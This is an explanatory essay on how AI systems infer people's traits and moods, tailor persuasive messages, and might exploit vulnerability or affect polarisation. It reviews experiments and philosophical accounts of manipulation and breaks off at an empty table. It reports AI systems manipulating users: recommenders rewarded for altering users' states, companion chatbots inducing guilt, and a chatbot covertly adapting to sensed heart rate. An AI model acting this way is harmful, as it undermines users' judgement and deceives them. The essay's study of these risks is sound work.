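# Personalised Persuasion by AI, Emotional Vulnerability, Echo Chambers and Polarisation

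## The claim in outline and the terms it needs

Persuasion means changing someone's attitude, belief or behaviour through communication. Personalised persuasion is the attempt to do this with a message adapted to that person. Canvassers and salespeople have always done it using their own judgement, while artificial intelligence (AI) systems do it from data, for millions of people at once. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or undermining a person's capacity to reason and decide. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as an AI system adapting its behaviour to what it knows or can infer about an individual user. These facts make up the user's profile, and tailoring is personalisation applied to a persuasive message.

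The public worry about such systems usually arrives as one story. It contains five claims:

1. Systems can infer what moves a person.
2. Tailored messages persuade better than one generic message for everyone.
3. Systems can exploit emotional need, such as loneliness or grief.
4. Personalisation creates echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views like their own.
5. These effects add up to a more divided society.

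Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalised models but covers nearly the whole chain in about a page. A model that understands a user's values, biases and emotional weak points could pick the appeals that work best on that user. It could also keep supplying opinions the user already holds. If everyone had such a model, people might lose the shared facts that public argument needs. Gârbacea appropriately writes "could" and "might" throughout, because the passage lists risks and measures hardly any of them.

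Each claim can be true or false on its own. A system might infer someone's personality correctly but be no more persuasive as a result, because the same argument works on nearly everybody. A companion chatbot might deepen a lonely user's dependence without involving politics. Voters might come to detest the other party even if their news feeds stay fairly mixed.

AI can change people's opinions with little help from personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, in which language models argued for a set position on a political issue. Conversations with the leading models of the time moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, and using information about the person added 0.43 of a point. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare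 and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the evidence on personalisation as mixed, with some studies finding a gain of about 3 points and others little or none.

One step in the causal chain may even work in the opposite direction. Gârbacea cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, and blames training on pooled preferences. That worry is about sameness, which is the opposite of people being enclosed in separate bubbles.

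### Three technologies

Targeted advertising personalises who sees a message. An advertiser describes an audience and a platform shows the advert to the people in it, though the advert itself may be identical for all of them. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, examined the adverts that a Canadian firm had placed for campaigns in the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, and found that the campaigns had used Facebook's standard tools. Some campaigns selected users by age, location, gender and interests. Others supplied their own dataset, from which Facebook built a "lookalike" audience of users who resembled the people in it. One audience consisted of visitors to a campaign's website. Targeting individuals or small groups is called microtargeting.

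Feed ranking personalises the order of posts on a social media platform. Software gathers the posts a user might see, predicts from past behaviour how likely that user is to click on, answer, share or linger over each one, combines the predictions into a score and sorts the posts by that score instead of by time. Few people scroll far, so the order largely determines what they see. Usually nobody is trying to persuade the user of anything in particular. The fear is about a side effect, and it has long been raised in research on recommender systems, the broader category that includes ranked feeds. Akbulut and colleagues summarise earlier work which held that such systems may shape their users' preferences instead of following them.

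Chatbots personalise the words themselves. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce more text, then trained further to hold a conversation. The same model can serve every user, because software can add facts about each user to the text the model processes before it replies. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind built two versions of this for an experiment. One chatbot had a memory, which was a running summary of the user's earlier conversations. The other had a profile that a language model had written from a long questionnaire, turning a score of 4 out of 5, for example, into "often stays on task". Developers can also adjust the model's parameters to suit a user, but this takes more work.

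Evidence about one of these technologies applies poorly to the others, because a system can adjust quite different things in an advert, a ranked feed and a conversation. But the technologies are starting to overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have begun to put sponsored content into chatbot conversations and to run AI sales agents on their websites.

### Where the worry came from

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein shaped the political version of the worry in *Republic.com* (2001). He argued that people who could choose in advance everything they read would lose their chance encounters with other opinions and the shared experiences that a democracy depends on. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser moved the blame from readers to software. He described search engines and social networks that narrow what each user sees without the user asking for it or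 noticing. Both books were mainly about what people fail to come across, rather than about persuasion.

The claim about persuasion reached the general public in 2018 through Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy owned by the SCL Group. Christopher Wylie, who had worked there, gave the *Guardian* a cache of documents, causing a scandal over Facebook data that the firm had acquired without people's informed consent. The data came from a personality quiz app by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. Some 300,000 people used the app, but it also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz answers and the pages that people had "liked" to model the personality traits of both the quiz-takers and their friends. Cambridge Analytica received data on about 30 million American voters and matched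 them with electoral and consumer records. It then computed further scores, such as partisanship, and grouped similar people so that a campaign could target them with adverts.

The firm claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. After a three-year investigation covering 700 terabytes of data, the ICO thought this was probably an exaggeration. It found that the firm relied mostly on well-known methods and freely available software. The firm's models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but were likely much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their leadership was telling the public. The ICO found no involvement by the firm in the British referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. It suspected that Kogan's data had been used in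 advertising for the 2016 American presidential election, but could not trace which data was used in which part of a campaign. That October, an article in the New Statesman observed that many people still believed the firm had played a key role in the Trump and Brexit votes, and that this belief had become harder to maintain.

None of this proves that the adverts failed. The ICO enforces data protection law, so it established what data the firm collected and how the firm processed it, but did not measure whether any advert changed a vote. The affair is strong evidence of how easily personal data leaked from Facebook, but it provides hardly any evidence on whether tailoring works.

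Chatbots then revived the fear. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicted that "personalized persuasion at scale" could cut the cost of political campaigning and remove nearly all the humans from it. The paper starts from the premise that persuasion works best when it is personal, and supports this with customer figures, for instance that 76% of customers feel frustrated when recommendations are not personalised. Those figures show what customers like, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a tailored argument changes more minds than a good generic one.

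### Kinds of polarisation

A "more divided society" can mean several things. In *Political polarization and mental wellbeing*, a review of 34 studies, Mahir, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish three that matter here.

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy. If one party's voters average 30 on a 0-to-100 scale of support for a carbon tax and the other party's average 70, the distance is 40. Affective polarisation is the difference between how people feel about their own side and how they feel about the other. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtracting one rating from the other, so someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 scores 50. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people think the two sides are. People tend to overestimate the real distance,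 and this mistake can cause resentment even where the actual disagreement is moderate.

These can move separately, as *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the experiment, 1,983 American adults had a short conversation with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue of their choice. Compared with a chatbot from the participant's own party that agreed, a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed narrowed the gap in warmth by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5 before the conversation. It also reduced the perceived distance between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points, from 49.5. Participants' own positions did not measurably move.

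A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them also narrowed the gap in warmth, by 3.1 points, but mostly because people cooled towards their own side. This counts as less affective polarisation, though few would call it reconciliation. When Kim and colleagues asked the same questions again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared.

### How experiments measure an effect

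In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to groups at random, treat the groups differently in one respect and compare the average results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody recorded, so a later difference too large to put down to chance must come from the treatment. Comparing heavy and light users of chatbots does not by itself show what chatbot use causes, because people who are already lonely may turn to chatbots more.

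The choice of comparison group matters as much as random assignment. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some used a chatbot with a memory, some used one with a profile, and the rest used an ordinary chatbot that kept nothing from one day to the next. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on the repeated conversations than on personalisation. Without the ordinary chatbot for comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken the effect of repeated conversations for an effect of the memory.

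Researchers usually report a result with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For the 0.43 points that personalisation added in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the range was 0.22 to 0.64. It excludes zero, so the gain is probably real, but even 0.64 points is tiny. The interval does not account for differences between the experiment and ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, points out that researchers in these studies pay people to talk to a chatbot, whereas outside the laboratory the hard part is getting their attention at all.

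Studies report the size of an effect in different units, and an invented example helps to connect them. Suppose 2,000 residents rate their support for a new tram line from 0 to 100, and half of them, chosen at random, read a leaflet first. The readers average 55 and the others 50, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 in both groups. If anyone above 50 counts as a supporter and the answers follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 58% of the readers and 50% of the non-readers support the tram.

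| Measure | Calculation | Effect of the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 0–100 scale | 55 − 50 | 5 points |
| Standard deviations | 5 ÷ 25 | 0.2 |
| Percentage points | 58% − 50% | 8 percentage points |
| Odds ratio | (58 ÷ 42) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) | 1.38 |

All four rows describe the same change. The odds in the last row are the number of supporters divided by the number of non-supporters, and the odds ratio is the readers' odds divided by everyone else's. The odds ratio is the easiest of the four measures to misread. An odds ratio of 1.38 looks like 38% more supporters, but the share of supporters has risen by only 16%, from 50 in a hundred to 58. Cochrane, an organisation that sets standards for reviews of medical research, warns that this error is common in published work and always inflates the effect.

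The conversion between the units also depends on how spread out opinions are. If the residents' opinions had been less spread out, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would have equalled 0.5 standard deviations and turned about 19 people in every hundred into supporters.

Persuasion researchers use "percentage points" in two senses. Hackenburg and colleagues mean points on the scale of agreement, so their result of 12 percentage points does not mean that 12 people in a hundred changed sides. Bengio and colleagues list that result in the same column of a table as a rise of 40 percentage points in an error rate, from an experiment on sabotage. They note that the studies measure effects in different ways, but listing the results in one column makes them look comparable. Plain percentages can also mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation with the model GPT-4o to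 be 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, a difference of 2.94 points on the scale.

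## Persuasion, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability

Experiments can measure how much a message influences people, but not whether that influence is fair. To judge fairness, philosophers distinguish between kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons to weigh. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable choice, as a robber's threat does. Manipulation covers much of what lies between the two, and philosophers disagree about what its forms have in common.

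The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, begins with an example in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with arguments. He could exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement or threaten to end their friendship. Most people would call these tactics manipulative. A good definition of manipulation should include them but exclude harmless influence, such as dressing smartly for a job interview.

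### What makes influence manipulative

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the target neither notices nor could easily find out. People who notice an attempt to influence them can take it into account like any other fact. They cannot do this when the influence is hidden, which is why they feel played when they discover it. The account suits online technology, where users rarely know why an advert appeared at a particular moment. It is still in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

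But some manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips, is hard to miss. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the invented case of Zaire, an online marketing expert who sees more and more adverts for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and what the advertisers want, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts to hide an influence. Klenk objects that whether manipulation took place would then depend on how alert the victim was, even though the manipulator did the same thing either way. Their view would also encourage governments to train the public to spot tricks instead of restraining those who use them. The objection is strong, since on their view the same advert would manipulate a naive customer but only tempt Zaire.

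Another account holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the perfect example if it worked as people imagine. Under a strict reading, though, nothing Irving might do counts as manipulation, because Tonya still thinks before she gives in. If the definition covers all non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking count as manipulation too. Treating emotion as part of reasoning avoids that result but leaves open the original question of which emotional appeals are manipulative. A more promising account is that manipulation undermines reason. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argues that manipulators make use of people's ability to respond to reasons and turn it against them.

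The trickery account explains how this might happen. In Robert Noggle's version, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the decision. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. It is therefore fair to appeal to someone's fear of a real danger, but not to exaggerated fear. The account also covers manipulation that uses true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of telling people about real plane crashes to keep them from boarding a flight.

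Defining manipulation as trickery does not account for emotional blackmail. If Irving threatens to sulk unless Tonya does what he wants, she may be right to believe that he will. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, but this leaves out misdirection, which puts no pressure on anyone. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers both kinds of case without explaining what they have in common. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake, because a person who yields to pressure acts against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, doubts that any strict definition is possible and treats manipulation as a matter of degree.

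### Systems without plain intentions

Irving wants something from Tonya. It is less clear whether software manipulates users when it tests thousands of notifications and keeps the ones that hold their attention longest. The software may settle on tactics that nobody chose but that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them.

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. One of their examples is a video platform that draws users into a long series, relying on people's reluctance to abandon something they have already spent hours on. The system has an incentive to do this if it raises the system's reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's choices through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system could increase its reward by changing that state.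 Rewarding a system for months of viewing gives it more opportunity to do so than rewarding it for the next click. An incentive alone is weak evidence that a system manipulates users, because training may never produce the tactic.

Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which makes no claim about consciousness. They suggest that one sign of intent would be that the system adapts, for example by no longer recommending long series if these stopped keeping people watching. This would show a systematic pattern rather than an accident. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and Carroll and colleagues stress that the designers remain responsible in any case.

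Covertness and harm are no easier to measure. Asking users whether a system influenced them may prompt them to answer yes. To measure harm, researchers have to compare users with how they would have been under an alternative, such as a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Choosing the alternative involves judging which changes in people are acceptable. If the definition of manipulation left out harm, a program that chooses maths exercises would count as manipulating its pupils whenever it taught them something.

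Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation, though they think covertness is probably necessary. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness only as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

It is also possible to judge the output and leave the system's aims aside. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, call an output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

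- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- It does this by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to weaken the person's ability to decide well and independently.

A reviewer can apply this to a transcript without knowing the intent behind it. The verdict may still be mixed, as when a fitness coach cites sound medical evidence but also shames a client about their body.

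El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. A fair process might still have a bad outcome, as when honest arguments for a healthier diet lead to an eating disorder. They rank six mechanisms of persuasion by the risk of harm in the process, and personalisation comes lowest. Giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break does not weaken their judgement, and suiting an argument to its listener can even be part of arguing well. If this is right, personalisation is not wrong in itself, and the danger is that it makes other tactics more effective, as when a system aims scare stories at an anxious person.

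Klenk's own definition of manipulation is based on carelessness. Someone manipulates a person by trying to make them do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons for it. This definition suits systems that companies train to hold attention, because the training can reward whatever keeps users there without any check on whether it gives them a reason to stay. Investigators could also look for carelessness in a company's records of what it measured and tested. But the definition is very broad. It includes parents who steer small children without explaining themselves, and Klenk accepts that such manipulation is often permissible.

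### Who is vulnerable

Vulnerability can mean membership of a group, such as children, people with an intellectual disability or people in poverty. It can also mean a passing state, such as grief, exhaustion or loneliness. El-Sayed and colleagues mention both kinds of factor, listing age and mental health alongside the timing of a message. Group membership is often easy to identify in advance, for example from a date of birth, but it is only a rough guide to how vulnerable a person is. Many old people are shrewd, while a prosperous man of forty may be easy to exploit in the week after his wife's funeral. The two kinds also overlap, since poverty makes financial panic more likely.

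The work of Susser and colleagues can be used to argue that digital systems make everyone vulnerable at some moment. Everyone has bad days, but a salesman who was a stranger used to have no way of knowing when. Online activity now leaves traces of them, and the devices that collect these traces can also deliver a message at the right time. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "anxious". Facebook said it had never used this to target adverts, but did not deny that it could. The argument depends on how accurately systems can detect moods, which is an empirical question.

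One objection to calling everyone vulnerable is that the word then no longer identifies who needs special care, so a child's claim to protection looks no stronger than a stockbroker's. Such a broad definition may also justify too much interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the idea that manipulation undermines people's choices can itself serve to take choices away from them, especially from those outside the elite.

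The objection is much weaker if vulnerable groups and passing states of vulnerability serve different purposes. Group membership is a way to identify people who need protection whatever the circumstances, while passing states are a way to define what conduct to forbid, namely targeting someone because they are vulnerable at that moment. A rule against this would protect the particular person the system targets.

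But such a rule would be hard to enforce. Courts often ask how an advert would affect a reasonable person, and Carroll and colleagues report the legal argument that this test fails when an advert targets one individual at one point in the day. A company may produce so many versions of an advert that it cannot recover the one a customer saw. An investigator trying to prove that the customer was grieving at the time might also need the same intimate data that caused the worry.

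### Is it wrong to tailor a message to emotion?

The case against doing so can be set out in five premises:

1. A system chooses a message, or the moment to send it, according to a person's emotional state.
2. In that state, the person weighs reasons less well than usual.
3. The message succeeds because of that weakness.
4. Influence that succeeds by exploiting a weakness in someone's reasoning is manipulation.
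5. Manipulation is wrong unless something more important outweighs the wrong.

It follows that tailoring of this kind is wrong unless something outweighs it.

Doctors, teachers and friends adapt to people's moods all the time. A doctor may let the shock of a diagnosis pass before discussing treatment, and a friend may wait for a calm evening to bring up someone's drinking. The first premise is true of them, and sometimes the second, but not the third, because they choose the moment when the listener can think most clearly. These examples therefore refute any blanket rule against responding to emotion, but not the full argument. The second premise also needs care because, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, good decisions take relevant emotions into account, and fear can alert someone to a real danger.

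Working in a good profession does not justify every method of persuasion. An early study of medical consent describes a physician who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms, and the study classes this as manipulation even though the drug is medically necessary. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. Patients expect a doctor to notice their mood and act on it for their benefit, but shoppers have no such understanding with an app that earns money from each purchase.

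The fifth premise is the most disputed. Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it leaves people unable to understand their own choices. Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, since small manipulations, such as soothing a nervous guest, make social life easier. He defines manipulation broadly enough to include such kindnesses, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means.

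### Four hard cases

**A stop-smoking message timed to a craving.** Suppose a smoker installs an app that predicts cravings and, when one is due, reminds her why she wanted to stop. The timing depends on a moment of weakness, so the first two premises hold, but the message works against that weakness. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between wanting a cigarette now and wanting to stop smoking, and the app serves the second wish, as she asked it to. None of the accounts gives much reason to object. If a health agency instead bought her data without her knowledge and sent her exaggerated pictures of disease, the influence would be hidden and would rely on trickery. It might still do more good than harm, but an honest reminder would be better.

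Suppose a lender shows a truthful loan advert, with the correct interest rate, to someone in financial panic. Susser and colleagues mention a similar case, in which banks target desperate people with high-interest loans. On the hidden-influence account, the advert is manipulative if the borrower does not know that signs of panic triggered it. On the trickery account, the only possible objection is that the advert keeps the borrower's attention on tonight's money and away from next year's debt. On the pressure account there is no objection, because the pressure comes from the borrower's landlord and not from the lender.

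Now suppose the advert openly states why it appeared. The influence is no longer hidden, but it still seems wrong to charge a ruinous rate to someone with nowhere else to go. El-Sayed and colleagues call this exploitation, meaning taking unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. A lender can exploit someone without manipulating them. But people who are short of money are also the ones who need loans, and a fair loan may be their best option. It therefore matters whether a lender chooses customers because they need money or because they are panicking, since only need is a reason to borrow.

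A chatbot may tell a user that it will miss them. If, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, AI systems have no emotions or bonds, the statement is false and may be a trick. Yet most users know that they are talking to software. Freire, Nahon and colleagues argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that this knowledge may not stop people from responding as if the software had a mind. Whether the influence is hidden is therefore a poor test of manipulation here, because a user can see the words, know what produced them and still be influenced by them.

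Pressure describes the case better. Knox and colleagues cite users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who wrote that they felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" it, and reports of companions that said they were hurt. Context also matters, since the same line from a character in a story the user had requested would be ordinary drama. Klenk's account would focus on the developer. If the company rewarded long conversations and never asked why users stayed, it was careless, whether or not anyone there meant to make them feel guilty.

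Suppose a party shows each voter only the true facts that will appeal to them. It tells parents about its new schools and pensioners about higher pensions, but tells neither group about the tax rise that will pay for both. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the ways to distort a choice, and on the trickery account it is manipulation if voters come away with a false picture of the whole programme. But voters expect campaigns to be one-sided, and ordinary leaflets leave out the tax rise too. Under Klenk's test, the answer depends on why the campaign chose these facts. They do give each voter a reason to support the party, but the campaign may have chosen them only because they work.

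Tailoring creates a further problem because voters may not know that their neighbours are reading something else, and opponents cannot easily answer a claim they never see. Much of this harm falls on public debate, even if every voter has decided sensibly on the facts they had. Definitions of manipulation may not cover this harm because they apply to one person's decision at a time.

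## How systems infer a person's traits and moods

Most of these cases depend on a system being able to identify who is panicking about money or which voters have children. The system needs data that differ between people with the trait and people without it, and a model that has learned the difference. The model's inference then has to affect the advert or answer the person sees.

### Traits from clicks and text

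Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed in 2013 that trivial online behaviour can reveal personal traits. They condensed the Facebook "likes" of some 58,000 American volunteers into 100 statistical patterns and fitted models that predicted traits from them. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. For a gay and a straight man the figure was 88%, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay group. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking a page about curly fries. The researchers did not have to explain such links to use them, but the method required data from thousands of people whose traits were already known.

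Language models removed that requirement, because their general training already covers many such links. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. Across 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, such as age, income and location, the best model's first guess matched the human labellers' answer about 85% of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human labour. The labellers could assign only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible labels, so the 85% figure applies to people who had left clues and is weak evidence about anyone else.

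Chatbot conversations contain many clues about their users. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated. They removed messages in which users openly described themselves, then asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. They scored the guesses by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the most common answer.

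The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to assume that users who asked technical questions were men and that users who wrote fluent English were American. It recognised only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A profile can therefore reveal one user's traits but get another's wrong. Voting preference was also hard to infer. Among 212 Indian users, chat histories predicted it better than search or viewing histories did, but the score was only 0.52.

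A model can infer a detailed profile of a person from a single conversation. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from one exchange. Pseudonyms protect people less than they used to, because models can sometimes identify an author from the writing alone. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, correctly named the author of 27% of the public texts for which it gave an answer.

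Personality is harder to infer than country or gender. Psychologists usually describe it using five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers measure how well a model's estimates match people's questionnaire scores using a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.3, a guess at whether someone is above or below average on a trait is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

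Kosinski and colleagues predicted personality traits from Facebook likes, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 between predicted and measured traits. Ten years later, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 from Facebook posts, according to a summary in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026). *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports correlations no higher than 0.27 from 555 interviews. A chatbot can do better by asking questions that draw out relevant information. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), the average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot was instructed to do this.

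In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained a small language model on the real ChatGPT logs of 668 people to sort users into three levels of each personality trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases but not all. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that its best accuracy was 61%. Language models have so far made personality profiling much cheaper but not much more accurate, though today's strongest models may do better than any of these.

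### Moods

Systems often do not need to infer a user's mood, because users describe it themselves. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages, and about one in nine of those messages concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood. But they warn that a description of fear does not establish a diagnosis.

Timing gives weaker clues. A message sent at four in the morning may come from an insomniac, a night nurse or someone on holiday. But OpenAI's question-and-answer page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists typical times of use among the signals for predicting whether a user is under 18. Voice recordings also provide pitch, pace and hesitation. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) notes that specialised models can already identify sensitive attributes from recordings, and tests whether general audio models can do so from the sound of a voice alone. Watches and headsets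 can measure heart rate or pupil size, but climbing stairs also raises heart rate and dim light also widens pupils.

Moods are also harder to check than traits. A researcher can give someone a personality questionnaire months later, but usually nobody records how a user felt when they typed a particular message, so a system can label thousands of people "anxious" without anyone finding out how often the label was right.

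In May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page document by two of Facebook's Australian executives. It described how Facebook could monitor posts and photos to determine when young people, some as young as 14, felt "insecure", "worthless" or in need of a confidence boost. Facebook denied using the analysis to target adverts, and said that the data were anonymous and aggregated and that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. The document is good evidence that staff saw commercial value in such moments, but it does not establish that Facebook could detect them accurately or that any advertiser used them.

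### From a profile to an answer

The simplest way to personalise a chatbot is to put the profile in the prompt, the text that the model processes before it replies. Akbulut and colleagues tested a chatbot with a memory. At the end of each day, software updated its running summary and added it to the hidden instructions for the next day. The model itself stayed the same, and its only information about earlier days came from that summary.

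Summaries of months of conversation would eventually become too long, so software can instead store many short notes and retrieve a few when they seem relevant. It commonly converts each note and the user's new message into lists of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar lists. It then adds the notes closest to the message to the prompt. Suppose a man mentions in March that his wife has died and asks in June for ideas for a quiet holiday. The software may retrieve the note about her death, and the model may then suggest somewhere suitable for a person travelling alone. That suggestion could be considerate, or it could serve the interests of a company selling expensive cruises. A note such as "feels hopeless about work" can also stay in the store after the feeling has gone.

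Developers can also build the profile into the model. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples that suit a user or type of user, which changes its parameters. Another method uses a separate reward model to score possible replies, for example by predicting how much the user will like each one. The chatbot can draft several replies and send the highest-scoring one, or developers can use the scores in further training. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which users preferred a model fine-tuned on their preferences to one that only had their details in its prompt. That preference does not establish that a profile makes answers more persuasive. An investigator can read a stored prompt but cannot read a person's profile out of a model's parameters, so the choice of method affects oversight.

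### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a system that measured people's bodily signals and used them to adapt its arguments. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, software gave the model data on how much the signals had varied since its last message, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, the model received neither.

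Participants did not know about the sensing during the first two conversations. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Before the third conversation, an experimenter told them that the chatbot would read their signals. The difference then shrank to 0.33 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The disclosure may have caused this change, but so may the order of the conversations, because the disclosure always came halfway through.

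Over all four conversations, sensing was also associated with an extra opinion shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position, with a wide interval of 0.06 to 1.07. Participants moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). That share about doubled, although the odds ratio was 3.20. Telling people about the sensing did not clearly reduce the shift. One participant, who knew about the signals by then, "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

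The experiment does not show that the model inferred anyone's emotions. The chatbot always received the signals and the instructions to adapt together, and nobody tested the same instructions with random numbers in place of a pulse. The instructions may have made the chatbot more assertive regardless of the signals. With sensing, an average of 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without. Repeating the experiment with fake signals and several hundred people would largely settle whether the signals themselves made a difference.

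### Adverts that find their own audience

An advertising system can find vulnerable people without a profile that describes them as vulnerable. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, explain that Meta, the owner of Facebook, chooses between adverts by the advertiser's bid, the predicted chance that the user will respond and the quality of the advert. Leaving quality aside, a bid of £1 per response with a 3% chance of a response beats a bid of £2 with a 1% chance, because the first is worth 3p and the second 2p. Meta can also treat an advertiser's description of its audience as a suggestion and show the advert to other people who seem likely to respond.

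Suppose a lender asks a platform to find people who will apply for a loan. The platform shows the advert fairly widely at first and records who applies. If applicants tend to be online at three in the morning and to have read about overdraft charges, its model predicts a higher response from other users with the same habits. The platform then shows those users the advert more often and uses their responses to refine the prediction. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of incentive. Neither company has told the system to target desperate people, and the lender may never learn why its advert does so well at night.

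The advert's wording also affects these predictions. When El Fraihi and colleagues ran adverts with no targeting instructions, language written for a particular age group or gender shifted delivery towards that group by up to 8%. The shift occurred only when Meta's own predictions associated the content with that group.

### What adverts in ChatGPT use

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to its advertising rules between March and August. Adverts appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, and an auction then picks the advert.

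| | OpenAI's stated practice |
|---|---|
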